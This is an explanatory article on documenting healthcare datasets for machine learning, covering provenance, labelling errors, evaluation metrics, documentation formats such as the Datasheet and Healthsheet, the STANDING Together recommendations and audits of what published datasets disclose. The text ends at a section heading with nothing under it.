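# Documenting Healthcare Datasets for Machine Learning: What Curators Should Disclose and Consumers Should Check

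## How patient records become datasets, and what is lost on the way

Developers train and test medical machine learning programs, such as those that recognise pneumonia, on datasets of X-rays, blood results, diagnoses and notes. Most of these data come from hospitals and clinics, which produced them while treating patients and sending out bills. Dataset documentation is a written account of where the data came from, what they contain, how people changed them, what is wrong with them and which uses the owner permits. Developers who reuse a dataset often had no part in collecting it, so the documentation may be their only source of information about the hospital it came from.

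*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents a glossary and the 29 recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data. The glossary defines a dataset curator as any person or organisation involved in creating a dataset, whether by choosing what to measure or by sampling, structuring, processing or releasing the data. A dataset consumer, which the glossary calls a "data user", is anyone who uses the dataset during the life of an AI health technology. The data origin is the event or setting that first generated the data, such as care in a particular Geneva hospital. A source dataset is an existing dataset that a curator uses to make all or part of a new one. Every dataset has at least one data origin, but many have no source dataset. A label is information attached to a single unit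 of data to give it meaning, such as "pneumonia" for an X-ray, and is usually what a model learns to predict.

### From the clinic to the public file

An invented patient, a woman of 71, comes to a Boston emergency department late on a Sunday in January 2014 with a fever and a cough. The physician suspects pneumonia and orders a chest X-ray and blood tests. What happens to her records next can be modelled on two real collections from the city's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the X-rays. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the blood tests and much of the remaining hospital record.

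What gets into a patient's record depends on what someone decided to do, and the reasons are only partly medical. Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) give the example of blood pressure in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*. British payment rules encouraged family doctors to measure it across the whole population, while Dutch rules did so only for patients with chronic diseases such as diabetes. In a dataset that pools the two countries, the Dutch records have gaps because doctors had less reason to take the reading, but the gaps look like careless recording.

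A physician's worry about a patient affects which tests they order and when, so the orders themselves carry information. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, the presence of an order was associated with the odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests in a further comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. Hospital staff collect routine blood samples in the early morning, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains, so a sample taken at another hour often comes from a patient someone was worried about. The same review reports that researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in intensive-care glucose values to biology, when part of it came from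 heavier sampling of sicker patients. If a patient has blood drawn at eleven at night, the file records the value and the time but not the reason for the test.

Staff then record some of what they learn and leave out the rest. The radiologist who reads her X-ray has a short text on her condition and the reason for the examination, can call up her earlier images, and can adjust the contrast on the screen, but only some of this reaches the report. If she mentions heavy drinking, her doctor may hesitate to record it where colleagues will see it. Verheij and colleagues note that payment rules can also shift a diagnosis from "depression" to "low mood". Her smoking may appear only in a note. Kohane, Aronow and colleagues (2021), in *What Every Reader Should Know About Studies Using Electronic Health Record Data*, warn against taking a missing smoking code to mean a non-smoker. *Configurable Clinical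 Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) cites a large primary care database in which only 13% of the clinical concepts in free-text notes had a counterpart in the coded fields. After she goes home, trained coders turn the signed notes into a list of billing diagnoses, roughly in order of importance. Johnson and colleagues caution in their account of MIMIC-IV that the billing department has little incentive to get that order exactly right.

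Extracting patient records involves many choices, which can change the resulting dataset. *Implications of Data Extraction and Processing of Electronic Health Records* (van Essen, Twickler and colleagues, 2025) compared two Dutch research databases that had received the same year of records from the same eight general practices. One database contained 47,517 patients and the other 44,247. Among the 41,857 people present in both, the average number of illness episodes per patient was 1.61 in one and 3.74 in the other, probably because one database kept episodes as the doctors had entered them, while the other built them with an algorithm that also used records from the two previous years. For ordinary consultations and visits, which both databases defined the same way and processed little, the averages were 4.33 and 4.30, with no significant difference. A consumer with only one of the databases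 would see nothing odd. Even the research team, which included a co-founder of one of the databases, lacked detailed information on the processing steps.

MIMIC-CXR covers patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. For these patients, the curators took every chest X-ray the hospital held from those years. The dataset therefore includes X-rays they later had on a ward in that period, but leaves out patients whose only X-ray was at an outpatient appointment. Consumers cannot work out this rule from the images. They often add a filter of their own, such as keeping only patients with enough blood results to analyse, which favours sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those whom anaesthetists had graded as having life-threatening disease had 5.05 times as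 many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients.

De-identification, the removal or alteration of details that could reveal who a patient is, removes more information. The curators of MIMIC-CXR shifted each patient's dates to around the 22nd century, which preserved the intervals between visits and the time of day but not the season or weekday. They also cut the section of each report that contained clinical information copied from the patient's record, and put black boxes over any text in the images that might identify the patient. In MIMIC-IV, they provide a range of years for each patient (such as 2011–2013) so that consumers can account for changes in medical practice.

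The invented woman's X-ray still needs a label. Public chest X-ray datasets typically take their labels from a single source, usually either a program that processes the radiologists' reports or people who annotate the images (*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, 2026). Programs can misinterpret the reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a report on a feverish patient with a history of lymphoma. The radiologist saw nothing to suggest pneumonia, but CheXpert, a widely used automated labeller, marked the image as pneumonia and lung cancer. The same could happen to the woman's X-ray. Her doctors would know within days whether she had pneumonia, and the radiologist would know what the report meant, but the dataset would contain only a 1 in the pneumonia column.

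In the released dataset, she has random identifiers and a folder on PhysioNet, a research data platform where consumers must complete a training course and sign an agreement before downloading anything. Another team may then select a few thousand images, merge them with another collection and publish the result, making MIMIC-CXR a source dataset. Documentation is easy to lose at this stage. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found no description of the study population in 41% of the tasks that competition organisers set for developers. Commercial vendors can be even more opaque. In *The impact of commercial health datasets on medical research and health-care algorithms*, Alberto, Alberto and colleagues (2023) warn that researchers who buy such data may not know what biases it contains.

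### Three kinds of limitation

Some of these losses are detectable limitations, which a consumer can find by analysing the data, without help from anyone at the hospital. For example, they can find by counting that a dataset has few women, that a third of the blood results are blank, or that black boxes cover parts of some images.

Others are curator-known limitations, which consumers cannot detect from the data alone, or can detect but not explain. The emergency-department rule is one. Another is that the curators of MIMIC-IV cut off dates of death one year after a patient's last discharge. A blank therefore means that the patient was alive at that point, and a consumer who took it to mean long-term survival would build a bad model even though the data were correct. For *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts on health data, who described many such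 cases. One clinician said that "X's neonatal unit" would mean something to an insider but to hardly anyone else. Another participant had to ask data providers whether "sex" meant sex at birth or the patient's own identification.

Statistical skill is a poor substitute for this knowledge. Kohane and colleagues point to two COVID-19 studies that *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published and then retracted within two months. Specialists in health records saw warning signs that the journals' reviewers had missed, including the claim to have obtained 100% of the record data.

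The remaining limitations have not been measured. Verheij and colleagues list 13 possible sources of bias between the consultation and the analysis, and acknowledge that the size and direction of their effects are largely unknown. Alderman and colleagues also acknowledge that some changes in data over time may be undetectable. Further work can sometimes measure a limitation. For example, pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen, read too high in people with darker skin. Separate measurements were needed to show this error because it is not visible in the stored readings.

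The boundary between what curators know and what nobody knows is blurry, because much of the knowledge sits with nurses, coders and software vendors whom the curator may never have asked. Vendors also often keep the workings of their extraction software secret as intellectual property. Still, the basic reason for documentation is that curators know more about a dataset than its consumers do. Documentation can be free text or follow a structured format such as a datasheet or its medical adaptation, the Healthsheet. Writing down a known limitation takes the curator some time, but a consumer may be unable to rediscover it. Curators can at least write "unknown" for unmeasured limitations, and Alderman and colleagues recommend leaning towards disclosure when in doubt.

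### How health data differ from data collected for machine learning

Most health data are collected for purposes other than machine learning. British primary care records, for example, exist to keep care continuous, serve as a legal document and support payment, according to *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records*. In 1991 the medical informatician Johan van der Lei proposed what he called the first law of medical informatics: data shall be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. He argued that health data are easy to misread outside their context.

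*Three controversies in health data science* (Peek and Rodrigues, 2018) gives evidence for and against van der Lei's law. In its favour, the paper cites a study in which some physicians updated the patient's problem list at 5% of visits and others at 60%, so an empty list means different things depending on the doctor. Against it, routine records cover patients whom clinical trials leave out, and in numbers no trial could enrol. One study of cancer after CT scans, for example, included 10.9 million Australians. Taken literally, the law would rule out most medical machine learning. Verheij and colleagues prefer an older standard from the quality expert Joseph Juran, under which data are good if they are fit for their intended use. That rule seems more workable, but it requires anyone who reuses data to know where they came from.

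The records are also nested. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients, an average of nearly six images per patient. If a developer splits the images at random into a training set and a test set, images of the same patient can end up in both, and the model may score well partly by recognising patients from the training set. Blood tests have more levels of nesting, with several measurements from one sample, many samples from one hospital stay, and several stays from one patient.

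Datasets are also often released without a fixed task. Johnson and colleagues released MIMIC-CXR for general work on image understanding, language processing and decision support. The missing season matters to someone studying influenza but not to someone locating a feeding tube, so no curator can list every limitation that will matter to users.

Privacy protections prevent consumers from checking the data against the original records. Consumers of MIMIC-CXR promise not to re-identify anyone, so they cannot look up a patient's chart when a value seems odd. The curators also cannot publish the code that prepared the dataset, because the de-identification used real patient information.

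### Measuring how well a model performs

Suppose a developer tests a pneumonia model on 1,000 X-rays from different patients, with these invented results:

| | Label: pneumonia | Label: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the X-ray | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition (80 of 170, or 47%).

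PPV depends heavily on prevalence. If the same model is used in a clinic where 1% of patients have pneumonia, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its PPV drops to about 7%. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 8 of the 10 with pneumonia and 99 of the 990 without it.

Most models produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold tends to raise sensitivity and reduce specificity. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Two models with the same AUC can still differ in sensitivity at the threshold a hospital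 uses.

All five measures are calculated as if every label were correct. If 20 of the 100 pneumonia labels in the table were mistakes by an automated labeller, and those were the 20 X-rays the model did not flag, its measured sensitivity would be 80% even though it had found every labelled patient who really had pneumonia.

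## Documentation formats and how often they are used

Consumers can allow for an unreliable automated labeller only if the curator discloses that a program made the labels. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers published five formats that curators can use to describe a dataset to human readers: the Datasheet, the Dataset Nutrition Label, Accountability Documentation, the Healthsheet and the Data Card. Only the Healthsheet is specific to medicine. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared all five and searched for examples of each in use, but found very few for health data.

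### Four general-purpose formats

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed that curators do the same for datasets. The Datasheet went through several drafts between 2018 and 2021 and has 56 questions in seven sections: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Curators should read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change the plan, and then answer each section when they reach that stage. Curators who build a dataset from old hospital records can't read the questions before collection, because the data already exist.

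Many Datasheet questions have follow-ups, so a bare "yes" looks incomplete. A curator who reports that some records are missing information also has to explain why. If the dataset is a sample, the curator has to name the larger set and explain how anyone checked that the sample represents it. The curators of MIMIC-CXR could explain their emergency-department rule in that answer. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the answers because they wanted curators to reflect on what they were doing. They did not intend a Datasheet to prove what a dataset contains or to track its provenance and versions.

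*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) proposes a label for datasets modelled on those on food packaging. Its prototype has seven modules and describes a dataset from the news organisation ProPublica on drug companies' payments to doctors. In later feedback, data scientists and dataset owners said that no single label could suit everyone and that people usually come to a dataset with a particular use in mind.

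*The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes the redesign, a web page with three panes. One pane gives an overview, and another contains written answers to questions, many borrowed from the Datasheet. In the third, "Use Cases & Alerts", the consumer selects an intended use and a type of prediction, and the page lists the known problems relevant to that choice. Colours show whether there is a known way to reduce each problem. The first datasets the team worked on included two public collections of skin images for melanoma research.

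This partly solves the problem that no curator can list every limitation for every use. But Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge that a label may miss harms from uses nobody anticipated. Whoever builds the label also needs access to the data, which the team had for its open datasets but would often lack for hospital records.

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, borrowed from software engineering, where teams write documents at each stage of a project. Their scheme has no official name, so Heinke and colleagues call it Accountability Documentation. It consists of five documents:

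- a requirements specification, on who needs the data and for what
- a design document, on whether an existing dataset would do and what compromises the new one makes
- an implementation diary, on how the team carried out the design and what surprised them
- a testing report, on whether the dataset meets its requirements and is safe to use
- a maintenance plan, on how the team will correct errors and replace stale data.

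Heinke and colleagues, who worked from the template printed with the paper, count only three. Hutchinson and colleagues want records made at the time to replace justifications produced afterwards. Curators of a dataset drawn from routine care can record the extraction as it happens, but not the years of care that came before it.

Google's Data Card summarizes a dataset under 15 themes, which teams can extend to suit their own datasets. Its template has room for detailed statistics on each data field, the handling of outliers and the checks that the team ran. *Data Cards* (2022) presents the cards as a way to explain what nobody could learn about a dataset by working with it, and to mark what remains unknown. This is close to the idea of a curator-known limitation.

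### What the Healthsheet added for medicine

To make the Healthsheet, Rostamzadeh and colleagues first revised the Datasheet based on research on machine learning in health. They sent the draft to 21 interviewees at least three days ahead, then went through the questions with each of them in interviews lasting 30 minutes to three hours. Seven had clinical expertise and six worked on machine learning for health. The interviewees' main complaints about existing datasets were unclear or scattered background information, subjective labels, and uncertainty about the inclusion criteria.

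The team also tried the questions on three public datasets. MIMIC-III holds intensive-care records from the Boston hospital that produced MIMIC-CXR. MSOAC holds data from multiple sclerosis trials, and Floodlight holds the results of tests that people with the disease take on their phones. Heinke and colleagues count 83 questions in 11 sections in the finished Healthsheet.

Many of the new questions are about versions. Health datasets often grow for years, and other researchers create variants by adding labels or selecting patients. A curator therefore states whether the dataset comes in fixed releases or updates continuously, what changed between releases and why, and whether a new release adds patients or adds data on existing ones. The curator also names widely used variants, such as MIMIC-Extract, which is derived from MIMIC-III.

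Other additions concern who could take part. The curator gives the inclusion criteria, the recruitment strategy, the languages that staff or an app used with patients, and any provision for disability. Multiple sclerosis, for example, can cause tremor and poor eyesight, which make a phone app hard to use, so a dataset of app results such as Floodlight may include too few patients with the worst symptoms.

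The Healthsheet's labelling questions cover much more than the Datasheet's. The curator states whether a label comes from a gold standard, such as a biopsy for cancer, or is a proxy inferred from other data. If a condition has several definitions, as acute kidney injury does, the curator gives the one used for the label. For labels made by people, the curator reports the number of labellers, their backgrounds and instructions, how often they agreed, and whether the consumer gets every labeller's answer or only a summary. One interviewee wanted to know whether a "heart attack" label was based on a blood test or on symptoms, because the choice can leave out women and ethnic minorities.

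Curators also list the devices they used and any confounding factors. For example, if healthy patients went through one scanner and sick patients through another, a model could learn to recognise the scanner.

The draft included a question about the research team's demographics because they may affect which diseases get studied. Most interviewees wanted to keep it, but four thought other questions mattered more. One of them argued that a team's demographics might explain why a dataset covers cystic fibrosis rather than sickle cell disease, but would do little to help people interpret the cystic fibrosis data. The final version covers both the team's demographics and its expertise.

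Rostamzadeh and colleagues filled in a Healthsheet for MIMIC-III from public sources and published it. MIMIC-III was one of the better documented of their three datasets, but they still had to leave about a dozen questions wholly or mostly unanswered. The gaps include the models of the measuring devices, the inclusion criteria, and how the hospital obtained patients' demographic details.

At least one of the answers they did give appears to be wrong. The entry on exclusions lists the selection rules of a separate study, which used the later MIMIC-IV to study patients coming off ventilators. Someone from the MIMIC team would probably have noticed the error immediately. Rostamzadeh and colleagues themselves propose that a dataset's owners verify whatever outsiders enter. All their interviewees said they would use a Healthsheet if a dataset came with one, but many saw little reward for the curators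 who would have to write it.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together covers what a curator should disclose, whatever the format. Alderman and colleagues drafted 30 recommendations from a systematic review and a survey. They then ran a Delphi study, in which participants vote and comment on proposals over several rounds. The first online round, in autumn 2022, had 194 participants, including data scientists, health professionals and members of the public. The second had 106. In the third, 71 participants considered a single proposal from a public consultation. In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham for two days to discuss, amend and vote on each item. They removed three and added one, which left 29.

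The online rounds were unlikely to remove any items, because exclusion required votes from at least 75% of participants, and no item reached that threshold. The 26 people at the meeting made all the cuts, keeping an item only if at least 70% of votes were in favour. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired survey participants may simply have accepted most items, and that forceful participants can sway a meeting. The study produced a broad and careful consensus on what curators should document, but it did not test whether this documentation leads to better models.

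Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for curators, and the other 11 are for consumers. The table gives the 18 in shortened form.

| Group | Item | What the curator writes down |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset as a whole | Summary | Origin, purpose and content, in plain language |
| | Identity and access | Permanent identifier, release dates, permitted uses, custodian |
| | Reasons for creation | Intended benefits, uses to avoid, funders, competing interests |
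| | Data origin | Where the data arose, why the curator chose that source, what patients were told |
| | Sampling and merging | How the curator selected and combined data, and the likely effects |
| | Shifts over time | Known or expected changes in population, practice or equipment |
| People in the data | Groups present | Which groups are there, how the curator defined them, which are missing |
| | Recording of attributes | Source of details such as ethnicity, any recoding, share "unknown" or "other" |
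| | Groups at risk | Groups likely to have worse health for social or structural reasons |
| Sources of bias | General limitations | Known or expected errors and biases that affect the whole dataset |
| | Modifications | Altered or synthetic data, with reasons and methods |
| | Missing data | Amount, nature, causes, differences between groups, any filling in |
| | Acquisition and processing | Measurements that are less accurate for some groups |
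| | Exclusion | People whom the collection process was likely to miss |
| | Labels | Who chose and made them, use of proxies, risk of bias |
| Ethics and oversight | Ethics and governance | Laws, approvals, privacy measures, communities' rights over their data |
| | Public participation | Role of patients and the public, findings shared with them |
| | Formal assessments | Results of any earlier study of bias or social impact |

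Alderman and colleagues ask curators for a reflective statement on each item instead of a yes or no, mainly because no dataset is perfect. If auditors counted the items a dataset met, a curator who admitted that half the ethnicity data was missing might look worse than one who had never checked. They want people to see disclosing a gap as a strength and saying nothing about it as a limitation. They also avoided a fixed list of attributes because caste, for example, may be essential information in one country and meaningless in another. They accept that some items will be impractical, particularly early in development, and ask curators to explain any they cannot meet.

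The argument is persuasive as advice to a conscientious curator. It is less helpful to a journal editor with 50 submissions, who can spot an empty box in seconds but may need a specialist to judge a reflective statement. Alderman and colleagues let funders and regulators decide whether to make the recommendations compulsory. They don't prescribe a layout, but suggest that curators consider a Datasheet or a Healthsheet.

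### How much the formats cover, and who uses them

The five formats often use different words for the same information, which makes them hard to compare. Six annotators working with Heinke and colleagues broke the templates and the STANDING Together recommendations into short statements of the information requested, such as "Details about the funding of the dataset". They settled disagreements as a group and merged duplicates with help from a language model. This left 138 distinct items, 76 of which appear in only one format.

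| Format | Distinct items | Items in no other format | Completed examples found | Examples for health data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 47 | 1 | 176 | 11 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 43 | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| Accountability Documentation | 49 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthsheet | 67 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Data Card | 53 | 28 | 55 | 1 |

The Healthsheet includes 98% of the Datasheet's items, but the overlap between most other pairs of formats is below half, so the choice of format greatly affects what a consumer learns. For example, only the Nutrition Label covers who wrote the documentation and how well they knew the dataset. This information would have helped readers of the MIMIC-III Healthsheet.

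The STANDING Together recommendations contain 51 items when counted by the same method. The Healthsheet covers 29 of them (57%), the most of any format, and the Data Card covers 16 (31%), the fewest. Thirteen items, including the creators' competing interests, attempts to reduce bias, and bias that labelling may have introduced, are in none of the five formats.

The Healthsheet's 57% seems low, given that Alderman and colleagues based many of their recommendations on the Healthsheet and the Datasheet, and Rostamzadeh worked on both the Healthsheet and the recommendations. The percentages depend on how the annotators split up the questions, and they assessed only the standard templates, which teams can extend. This limitation matters most for the Data Card, which is designed to be extended.

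Heinke and colleagues then looked for completed examples in the papers that introduced the formats, in works citing those papers, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and through looser searches. From 3,077 sources they report 260 completed documents describing 254 datasets, although their counts by format add up to 257. Only 18 were for health data. Citations were a poor guide to how often a format was used. The team could analyse 1,332 works citing the Datasheet paper, and 64 of them contained or mentioned an actual Datasheet.

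The true number of health examples is surely higher than 18. The team collected citations in March 2024 and searched GitHub in September 2024, so the figures were well over a year old when the paper came out in May 2026. Among the citing works, they kept only English-language journal articles that their university library could open and that used a format's name at least twice. This excluded conference papers, where much machine learning research appears. They could not see documents that companies and hospitals keep private, and they left out the dataset cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, because they regarded them as quick summaries. Nobody knows how many health datasets could have had such a document, so the study cannot give a rate. It also cannot show whether the STANDING Together recommendations have helped, because they were published in December 2024, after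 the searches. Still, finding only two Healthsheets some two years after the format appeared is a poor result.

The same team surveyed 29 people between July and September 2024. Five produced health data, 14 used it to develop AI, and 10 did both. Of the 29, 86% had heard of at least one format and 62% had prepared or used one. The most people, 27, had heard of the Datasheet, while only six had heard of Accountability Documentation.

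Each participant reviewed at least one randomly assigned template. In 37 of 45 reviews, consumers rated the template useful or very useful for developing AI responsibly. Curators were less enthusiastic about preparing one. In their 24 reviews, they rated the difficulty as neutral ten times and as "difficult" six times. The Datasheet was rated most favorably, with three of five reviewers finding it easy or very easy to prepare.

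Each format received only four to 11 reviews from each side, too few to rank the formats, and Heinke and colleagues ran no significance tests. They recruited partly through their own contacts and research programmes, so the participants probably knew more about documentation than most people in the field. Some of the comments on what was missing are puzzling. Participants who reviewed the Datasheet wanted it to cover ethical review and consent, but it already has questions on both. They may have wanted more detail, or they may have lost track of what is in a form with 56 questions.

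### What published datasets disclose

Curators can disclose a good deal in a journal article or on a website without using any of these formats. In *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets*, Galanty, Luitse and colleagues (2024) audited whatever documentation they could find for 37 public datasets released between January 2019 and June 2023. Fifteen contained MRI scans, five contained photographs of the back of the eye, and 17 contained electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Their audit tool, BEAMRAD, has 45 items in 11 sections, drawn from the Datasheet and two sets of guidelines for medical research.

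The documentation usually covered the basics, but curators were most likely to omit the information that a consumer would find hardest to recover. The documentation gave the place of collection for 34 of the 37 datasets and a motive for creating the dataset in 95% of cases. It gave the dates of collection for only 17, and without them a consumer cannot tell whether the data predate a change in treatment or equipment. Seven datasets had a description of how the curators had anonymised the data, seven had a description of limitations, five had adequate information about missing values, and four had figures for the main sources of error.

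Galanty and colleagues also had a rough test of whether guidelines help. Their image datasets came from a competition platform and appeared after the 2018 release of BIAS, a set of reporting guidelines for medical imaging competitions. Their ECG datasets came from PhysioNet, where they found no specific guidelines for describing a dataset. The two groups disclosed about the same amount overall, but the comparison is weak because the groups differ in many other ways. They also cite a study of competitions registered with MICCAI, a medical imaging society, in which 76% of recent competitions reported their labelling instructions inadequately, even though BIAS explicitly requires a link to them.

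The audit paper reports that 26 of the 37 datasets gave inclusion criteria, but its percentages for the three data types imply only about 18. The audit covers only two platforms and leaves out X-rays, health records, and datasets assembled from earlier ones. The documentation of those assembled datasets may well be worse.

Muthu and Shalen (2026) were harsher in *VIDS*, where they scored four of the best-known imaging datasets on 22 points. BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans, got 39%. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, which covers ten tasks such as outlining organs and tumours, got 30%. LIDC-IDRI, a set of chest CT scans, got 27%, and the CheXpert X-ray dataset got 20%. The biggest gap was in provenance, which here means who labelled each image, when, with what tool, and who checked it. The four datasets averaged 0.4 points out of five for provenance.

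Muthu and Shalen devised the VIDS standard, and the 22 points cover what it requires curators to supply, so a dataset in the VIDS format scores 100% by design. Some points have little to do with disclosure. One is for storing images in the file format that VIDS uses. Another is for segmentation masks (outlines drawn around a tumour or organ), which CheXpert has little need for because its labels apply to whole X-rays. Information that appears only in an accompanying article earns half a point at most. The totals therefore mix what the curators disclosed with how they formatted it. The finding on provenance is more convincing, because three of the four datasets had no record of who made each label.

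VIDS also comes with a program that checks a dataset against 21 rules, and Muthu and Shalen's example shows its limits. They converted 100 patients' scans from LIDC-IDRI, whose curators had removed the identities of the radiologists who marked the nodules. The new files credit the marks to a "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel", and the dataset still passes all 21 rules. Muthu and Shalen acknowledge that a bad dataset can pass, but they write that its weaknesses will then be visible to anyone who looks.

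### Formats that software can read

Heinke and colleagues did not count machine-readable formats, of which Croissant is a prominent example. Companies and academics developed it together as an extension of Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to search engines. According to *Croissant* (2024), a description has four layers: general information such as the name and version, the files that hold the data, how records fit together (for instance, which table row belongs to which image), and what the values mean for machine learning. An extension to Croissant adds fields for responsible AI.

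Croissant makes datasets easier to find and load without changing the data files. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that search engines can find a dataset described this way wherever its curators publish it, and that developers can load it directly into common machine learning software. In principle, a consumer could search for every chest X-ray dataset that records patients' sex without reading dozens of articles. Easy loading helps less with controlled-access datasets like MIMIC-CXR.

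Software can also check that a curator has filled in a field, or calculate some of the contents, such as the share of blank values in each column, but it cannot determine what the blanks mean. In MIMIC-IV, a program could count the patients with no date of death, but someone has to document the one-year cut-off on those dates. A Croissant file can include that note once a curator has written it. Gebru and colleagues' objection to automation seems right for such explanations, but less so for patient counts and file sizes, which a program can produce more reliably than a curator could by hand.

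## Provenance: where the data came from and why they were collected

The consumer's first questions will be about provenance, whichever format the curator chooses. Provenance is the traceable history of the data, from their origin through every later change. Consumers can sometimes redo a later step, such as filling in missing values, but they can't repeat the original data collection. In 2026, researchers in Australia investigated two health datasets with almost no account of their origin and found 125 published studies in which other teams had used them to build prediction models.

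### What a provenance statement contains

A provenance statement covers at least these points:

- who collected the data, and whom a consumer can ask about them
- where, down to the hospital or clinic if privacy allows
- when, with the dates of the care as well as the date of the extraction
- how, for example whether a nurse typed in a blood pressure or a monitor sent it
- the care system, including who can get treatment there and who pays for it
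- the purpose for which people first recorded the data
- who funded the collection and the release
- what patients agreed to, or which body allowed reuse without their consent.

The last four often explain patterns in the data. A free public clinic and a private one on the same street may treat quite different patients. Payment rules can affect how completely a column is filled in, as with blood pressure in Britain. A company that sells glucose monitors has a reason to recruit people who use them well. Consent affects what consumers may do with the data and also who is in them, because people who refuse are left out.

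The table compares three invented datasets on adults with type 2 diabetes.

| | Drug trial | Insurer's billing system | Phone app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in it | Volunteers who met the entry criteria | Customers who received care | People with a suitable phone who chose to use the app |
| When a blood sugar value appears | At visits fixed in advance, such as every 12 weeks | Usually never, because the bill shows only that a test took place | Whenever the user enters one |
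| What "diabetes" means | Trial staff confirmed it with a set test | A clinic put the code on a bill, perhaps for a test to rule the disease out | The user ticked a box |
| What a gap may mean | The volunteer missed a visit or withdrew | The patient needed no care, paid for it another way or changed insurer | The user lost interest, felt well or disliked the reading |
| Permission | A signed form for a stated study | Often a law or an ethics committee's waiver | Terms of service |

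Suppose a developer wants to know whether patients' blood sugar improved over a year. In the trial, it may have improved because of the drug, or because volunteers who see a nurse every 12 weeks take better care of themselves. In the app data, the average may improve because people with bad readings stopped entering them. The billing data can't be used to answer this question, but they may be the best of the three for finding out who later had a foot amputated, since hospitals bill for operations.

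Even large studies designed for research can disagree because they collected their data differently. *Can a blood test predict stroke?*, published in the International Journal of Population Data Science, reports that the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging showed no clear association between stroke and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood. Studies using the UK Biobank found a strong one. The two projects had recruited people of different ages and identified strokes differently. These differences may not fully explain the disagreement, but a developer who didn't know about them would have little idea where to start looking for an explanation.

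### One dataset, two statements

Suppose an invented public hospital group, the Marle Valley Trust, releases the records of 8,214 adults with diabetes so that developers can build models to predict foot ulcers. An inadequate provenance statement might read:

> This dataset contains real, anonymised records of 8,214 diabetes patients from leading hospitals. It includes demographics, blood results and foot ulcer status. It is clean and ideal for machine learning. Source: hospital data.

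All of this could be true, and a consumer still wouldn't know the country or the decade. An adequate statement for the same file might read:

> The Marle Valley Trust's data office extracted these data in March 2024 from the electronic records of the trust's two hospitals and nine diabetes clinics. They cover every adult with a recorded diagnosis of type 2 diabetes who attended a clinic between 1 January 2017 and 31 December 2022, except 312 who opted out. Clinic staff entered the data while treating patients. Care is free but requires a referral, so people who see only their family doctor about their diabetes are not included. Nurses look for foot ulcers at a yearly check. From April 2019 the regional health authority paid clinics for each completed check, and recorded ulcers rose by a third that year. We do not know which blood analysers the clinics used before 2018. The authority also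 funded the extraction, to help it plan foot clinics. The trust's ethics committee waived individual consent for research on diabetes care and approved no other use. The trust's data manager answers questions at the address below.

A developer can now see that the jump in ulcers in 2019 probably reflects the payment, that the file has few mild cases, and that insurers are not allowed to use it to set premiums. The curator also discloses that some information about the analysers is unavailable, which saves consumers from searching for it.

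Some real curators provide much of this. *Data from: Detecting diabetic retinopathy* (Daskivich, Gandhi and Ogunyemi, 2026) describes records that its curators used to predict an eye disease caused by diabetes. They report that the records come from a large urban safety-net system (in the United States, one that treats people whether or not they can pay), that the main cohort has 40,631 patients, and that clinicians saw these patients from 2015 to 2017. The curators also give their own names and e-mail addresses, and provide separate files with and without filled-in values.

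A good provenance statement doesn't make the data suitable. *Assessing the suitability of general practice electronic health records* (2021) used records known to come from 201,462 patients at 483 Australian general practices, but it still had to assess whether data that doctors had recorded for care were good enough for a model predicting knee replacements.

### Two Kaggle datasets without a source

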